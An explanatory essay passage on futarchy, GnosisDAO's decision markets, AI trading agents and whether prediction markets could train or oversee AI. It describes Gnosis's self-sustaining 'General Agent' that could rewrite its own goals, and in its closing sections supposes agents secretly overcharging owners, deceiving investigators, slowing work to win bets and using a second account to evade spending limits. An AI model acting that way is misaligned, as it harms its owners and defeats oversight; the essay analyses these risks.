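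Hanson would subsidize extra liquidity just before the organization starts measuring the price. He would also replace a fixed threshold like 1% with a statistical test of whether the gap could be due to chance. Such a test seems necessary in a pool where $249 can move the price by 1%.

### Distorted prices

The person who pushed the YES price to $103 spent $744 on GNO worth about $733 at the right price, so she risked only about $11 to put a favourable recommendation next to the ballot. Averaging the price over five days doesn't help if nobody trades against her all week. Lowering the NO price can cost even less, because the market cancels her NO trades if the proposal passes. *The Ethereum FAO*, another design based on Gnosis's framework, therefore includes an option to reject some successful proposals at random, so that such trades sometimes take effect.

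More is at stake when the market makes the decision. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, describes a hypothetical consultant who asks a DAO for $1 million for useless work. A fair price for the DAO's token would be $0.98 if the proposal passes and $1.00 if it fails, but the rule requires the "pass" price to be 2% above the "fail" price. The consultant therefore has to keep buying at $1.02, overpaying by $0.04 per token. If other traders sell the consultant 10 million tokens, this costs $400,000 and leaves the consultant $600,000 ahead. The scheme becomes unprofitable only if those traders sell more than 25 million tokens.

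AI agents could spot the consultant's scheme at once, but cheap research wouldn't give them the tokens or the capital to sell that much.

Secrecy can also deter traders from betting against a proposal they think is probably bad. In another of the post's examples, a trader thinks there is a 60% chance that a proposal with confidential terms is bad. Selling would earn her $26,000 if it is bad and lose her $60,000 if it is good. Her expected result is 0.6 × $26,000 − 0.4 × $60,000 = −$8,400, so she doesn't trade. An AI that reads everything public about the proposal faces the same odds as long as the terms stay secret.

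A proposer can also make rejection worse for the DAO. Suppose a company that provides a DAO's liquidity threatens to leave unless it gets an overpriced contract. The token may then be worth more if the DAO pays, in which case even accurate traders would price it in favor of the contract.

Someone familiar with Kleros replied that these attacks may be mostly theoretical. Holders who saw an organization accept one bad payment would expect more and sell at a discount of 5% to 10%, instead of the 1% or 2% the payment itself cost. The post's author answered that the same market rule applies to each new proposal, so one bad payment needn't lead to another.

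The author suggests having reviewers reject vague or threatening proposals before trading starts, but the reviewers could approve their own bad proposals and block other people's. GnosisDAO's pilot doesn't need such reviewers because GNO holders have the final say and can reject a proposal that contains a threat, regardless of the market price.

### What a conditional price measures

Even an undistorted price may not show what a proposal would cause. The same post describes a $600,000 advertising campaign that would be worth $1.2 million if a large exchange joined in and $100,000 if not. The chance that the exchange joins is 20%, so the campaign's expected value is

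0.2 × $1,200,000 + 0.8 × $100,000 − $600,000 = −$280,000.

The DAO should turn it down. But suppose the exchange may answer while the market is open. If the exchange joins, the campaign is worth $600,000 more than it costs, and the proposal will probably pass. If it declines, the proposal will probably fail and the market will cancel the trades on "pass". Traders therefore price the "pass" token mainly for the case in which the exchange joins, which can push the proposal over the threshold before anyone knows the answer. The author notes that the effect is self-limiting, because some bad campaigns then also pass and lower the price.

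GnosisDAO's advisory design makes this harder to avoid. For GIP-145, Futarchy Labs averaged the prices from 1 to 6 February, and the week-long vote began on 7 February. Voters could therefore act on news that traders hadn't seen. If holders approve spending only when the DAO's prospects look good, the YES price will be high partly for that reason. Hanson's answer is again to let the market decide at a fixed time. Some DAOs do this. Galaxy's *Conditional Markets Are Beginning to Blossom* counted $50.5 million under the control of decision markets at 22 DAOs in October 2026, about a third of what GnosisDAO's treasury alone held in June, not counting its GNO. But if the market made the decision, voters could no longer guard against manipulated prices and threats.

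A stricter remedy resembles Hanson's idea of picking some proposals by lottery. In a large, randomly chosen share of cases, the DAO follows the market's recommendation but cancels all trades. In the rest, the trades stand and a random draw decides whether to adopt the proposal. Traders earn money only when the decision was independent of the news, so their prices estimate what the proposal would cause. Random decisions would be hard to justify for a proposal like GIP-128, a 2025 request for $30 million a year for Gnosis Ltd., according to Alea Research (2025).

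AI traders can't replace that random draw. In the advertising example, the traders already price the "pass" token correctly, and better forecasters would reach the same price. According to the post, a well-informed trader may also prefer to profit from the bias by buying "pass" tokens early and setting an automatic order to sell them near the threshold. AI agents could do this on every proposal, which would push the "pass" price further from the proposal's real effect.

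## Markets as a way to train, coordinate and check AI agents

Köppelmann's interest in AI agents goes beyond using them as traders for a DAO. His March 2024 conversation with Habibian included a seven-minute chapter titled "AI agents as a new form of life" and a nine-minute one titled "training with prediction markets as RLHF". RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains AI models on people's ratings. The host may have worded the chapter titles, but 1E9, a German festival organizer, wrote in a speaker profile that year that Köppelmann considers AI agents on blockchains "a new form of life".

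He doesn't seem to have set out either idea at length since then. His colleagues gave Gnosis's later presentations on the subject at Ethereum conferences. Fior, Griffiths and Jung ran a workshop, *Bringing AI on-chain*, in November 2024, and in July 2025 Fior gave a talk, *AI agents on prediction markets*, that also covered futarchy.

### An agent that has to earn its living

Gnosis staff did try to build something like a living agent. In *Introducing the General Agent*, they asked whether a program could behave "like a living organism on-chain, which tries to survive, evolve and reproduce". The agent needed money to survive, because without it the agent couldn't pay blockchain fees and so couldn't act. It was meant to earn this money by betting on Omen.

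The team first tried instructing the agent to trade on prediction markets, then tried instructing it only to learn, survive and evolve. With the second set of instructions, it placed a bet within ten steps. It could also rewrite its own instructions and goals, which the team expected to make it more powerful in the long run. The post describes functions for checking a balance, trading and collecting winnings, but none for reproducing.

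The team's discussion left out the fees paid to AI companies, which were about $0.25 per run. Omen uses the constant product formula, so an agent that corrects a $10 market from 50% to 70% can expect to gain $0.83, or $0.58 after paying for one run. If the correct probability is 55%, the agent can expect to gain only $0.05 before the fee and lose $0.20 after it. An agent that mostly found markets with such small errors would run out of money even if all its forecasts were accurate.

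An agent can also support itself without being useful to anyone, for instance by running scams. Buterin has described something close to Köppelmann's new form of life as a mistake. Bitcoinist's *Vitalik Buterin Sounds Alarm on AI* quotes him as writing that "AI done wrong is making new forms of independent self-replicating intelligent life", while AI done right is "mecha suits for the human mind". It is unclear from Köppelmann's profile whether he thinks the new form of life is a good thing. Gnosis's team acknowledged that its question could be controversial and kept to the technical side.

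### Paying for services from a limited account

Gnosis expects agents to do business with each other as well as with people. In a forum post on Autonolas, it called blockchains the "substrate" on which agents would keep their records, pay each other and coordinate. Gnosis planned agents that would trade euros against dollars to steady the exchange rate for its payment service, and others that would write posts for the social network Farcaster. Gnosis and Olas had also designed mechs to be separate from agents, so that an agent could pay a mech for a skill it lacked.

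Each agent keeps its money in a Safe, and the owner can restrict what the agent's key can do. For example, an owner could put in $100, let the agent spend $5 a day on Omen and one mech, and require her own key for anything else. The agent would pay for forecasts out of the day's $5 and trade with the rest. If the agent malfunctions, she loses at most $5 a day until she notices and cancels its access.

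These limits control where the money goes, but the agent can still spend it badly. The mech's operator could buy YES tokens in a $10 market for $5.28, which moves the price from 50% to 70%, and then tell agents that the probability is 90%. The agents buy until the price reaches 90%, and the operator sells the tokens for $7.60. The operator makes $2.32 whatever the outcome, and every payment is within the owner's limits.

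Gnosis's plans for the General Agent would make such tricks harder to notice. A mech would prepare the details of a transaction, and the agent would sign it without knowing how the smart contract it was dealing with works. A list of permitted contracts would stop the agent from sending money to a stranger, but not from making a bad trade on Omen.

Bankless' *Ethereum's Agent Euphoria* says, "Payment solves access. It doesn't solve trust," and adds that the problem is most acute when agents deal with other agents. Bankless presents ERC-8004 as an answer. This Ethereum standard gives agents a public identity and lets their customers leave feedback. The feedback is most useful when customers can tell good service from bad, but they need to see many forecasts to do that. An operator can also invent customers to praise its own mech.

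Fior and colleagues proposed Ethereum as a source of trust for agents, which they described as normally seeking individual profit rather than collaborating. For example, a smart contract could hold a mech's fee until the event and pay it only if the forecast was good. That would give the mech a reason to be accurate, but a fee of a few cents wouldn't outweigh the $2.32 from the dishonest trade.

### Outcomes instead of human ratings

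If outcomes can determine what an agent gets paid, they can also be used to train it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the first model is trained to give answers that the second predicts people will like. Collecting the ratings is expensive, and people sometimes prefer a wrong answer that sounds right to a correct one. Forecasts don't need human raters because they can be scored against what actually happened.

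A simple way to score a forecast is by its squared error. If the event happens, a forecast of 0.8 has an error of (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04, and a forecast of 0.6 has an error of 0.16. If it doesn't happen, the errors are 0.64 and 0.36, so the more confident forecast does worse. Training would make the agent more likely to repeat the reasoning that led to small errors.

This score also discourages exaggeration. A model that has good reason to believe in a 70% chance can expect an error of

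0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21

if it answers 0.7. If it answers 0.9 or 0.5 instead, its expected error rises to 0.25.

A market can score an agent's forecasts as well as supply the questions. Under Hanson's logarithmic rule, a trader's profit measures how much her trade improved the price's accuracy. An agent that repeats the market's price earns nothing, however often the favourite wins, so profit is a better training signal than the share of correct answers.

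But profits depend heavily on luck. A trader who rightly moves a $10 market from 50% to 70% still loses money three times in ten. She would need about 90 separate markets of this kind for her average profit to be two standard errors above zero, a common threshold for ruling out chance. Training on a few dozen markets could easily reward bad reasoning that happened to pay off.

Outcomes also take time to arrive. A person can rate an answer within a minute, but a forecast about 2030 can't be scored until 2030. Developers can use old questions, but they have to make sure the answers aren't in the model's training data or available through a search tool. Otherwise the model learns to recall or look up results, and does worse on questions about the future.

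A bigger limitation is that outcomes can't replace most of what human raters do. No future event will show whether an answer was considerate, or whether an agent should have refused a request. A model can learn from outcomes to predict what an action will lead to, but someone still has to decide which results are desirable.

### The engine and the steering wheel

Buterin's answer is to combine markets with a trustworthy mechanism for judgment that has no financial incentives. In November 2024, he called the market the "engine" and this mechanism the "steering wheel", as quoted in DailyCoin's *Vitalik Buterin Challenges Prediction Markets to Join “Info Finance”*.

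In *From prediction markets to info finance*, Buterin describes a market on what a trusted panel would decide, an idea he credits to Hanson. The panel decides only 0.01% of cases, chosen at random or because they attracted the most trading, and traders in those markets win or lose based on its decision. In all other cases, people use the market's prediction. If a review costs $50, reviewing a million cases would cost $50 million, while this scheme would cost $5,000 plus any subsidy for the markets.

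Giving traders enough reason to take part is difficult. If the market returns everyone's money whenever the panel doesn't meet, an expected gain of $1.19 shrinks to about a hundredth of a cent. Stakes 10,000 times as large would restore the gain, but the trader would have to put up about $73,700 per question instead of $7.37. Buterin also considers paying traders according to whether the average price was closer to 0 or 1. That would pay out every time, but traders could profit by guessing what other traders will do and ignoring the panel.

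The Ethereum Foundation has tried the general idea in competitions. *Distilled Human Judgment*, a post by a member of its staff, compares it to a teacher who has 1,000 assignments to grade but can grade only 100. She can use those 100 grades to find AI models that grade as she would, then have those models grade the rest. The foundation was running two such contests, one to divide funding among Ethereum's open-source projects and one to spot accounts run by bots. The post also proposes using the method for AI alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people intend.

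Buterin suggests that DAO members should vote only rarely, and that people and AIs should predict how they would have voted. A market on the price of GNO would probably have favoured GIP-150, whereas a market on the vote should have predicted its rejection. But if members are about to make a mistake, a market on their vote will predict the mistake.

In 2026 Buterin proposed letting AI make some governance decisions as well. According to a February CoinDesk article reposted by MEXC, he wanted each DAO member to have an AI model, trained on their values, that would vote for them on thousands of decisions. Prediction markets would reward good proposals and filter out spam, and the agents would send only critical issues to a person. Cryptography would keep the votes secret to prevent bribery and coercion.

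This would save members a lot of time, and it could be fairer than the current practice of handing votes to a few large token holders. But AI traders would often be predicting the votes of other AIs, and members might never learn about an important issue that their agents failed to send them. Members could guard against this by personally reviewing a random sample of the votes, much as the panel does in Buterin's earlier scheme.

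In a talk on 25 March, *AI With Us, Not Without Us* (2026), Buterin criticized the vision of automating everything as fast as possible with enormous data centres that all run copies of the same thing. A DAO whose members all used the same AI model to vote would have the same uniformity on a smaller scale.

### Could markets oversee AI?

Köppelmann doesn't appear to have proposed prediction markets as a way to oversee advanced AI. His recorded arguments are about organizations' decisions and an economy of agents. Markets are also not among the safeguards listed in EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (5 December 2026), which covers Buterin's latest essay. In the essay, Buterin objects to a plan in which a supposedly safe company seeks a decisive lead, and calls for open models, distributed defences, cryptographic checks and international oversight.

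Still, a DAO that uses markets to judge proposals could easily use them to judge its agents too. Before giving an agent a larger budget, members could open a market on whether it will break its spending rules within a year. Anyone who had noticed a problem with the agent could earn money by betting that it will.

However, the market can only settle on what people later find out. Suppose there is a 30% chance that an agent is secretly overcharging its owner and, if it is, a 20% chance that anyone will discover it. A market on whether overcharging will be discovered should trade at 0.3 × 0.2 = 6%, and an owner who mistakes this price for the chance of overcharging will underestimate it fivefold. She could commit to thorough investigations of randomly chosen agents, but if an agent can deceive the investigators, accurate traders will predict that they find nothing. For a large enough catastrophe,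 the market fails altogether because traders don't expect to survive to collect their winnings.

AI traders may also make the same mistakes as the AI they are supposed to check. If nine agents are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority of them will be right about 90% of the time. If all nine run on the same model and make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 70% of the time, even though they always agree. Markets have an advantage over votes because a single trader with a different model can bet against the other eight and move the price. That trader needs enough money to do this, and profits only if the truth becomes known.

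A trader can also profit by causing the outcome it bets on. An agent that writes software for a project could bet that the project will miss its deadline, and then work slowly. In a $10 market that started at 50%, it could take at most $10 from the sponsor, so it would have little incentive to do this. But a market on a serious AI risk would need far more money to attract good research, and anyone able to cause the harm could profit from that same money.

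An owner could forbid her agent to trade on its own work, and its Safe could enforce the rule by blocking Omen, but an agent with access to a second account could still trade. Applying the rule to people would also exclude some informed traders, because the employee who knows that a project is late is often someone who could make it late.

The same problem affects training, because an agent that learns from its live trading profits gets the same reward for causing an event as for predicting it. Training on old questions avoids this, since the model can't change their answers.
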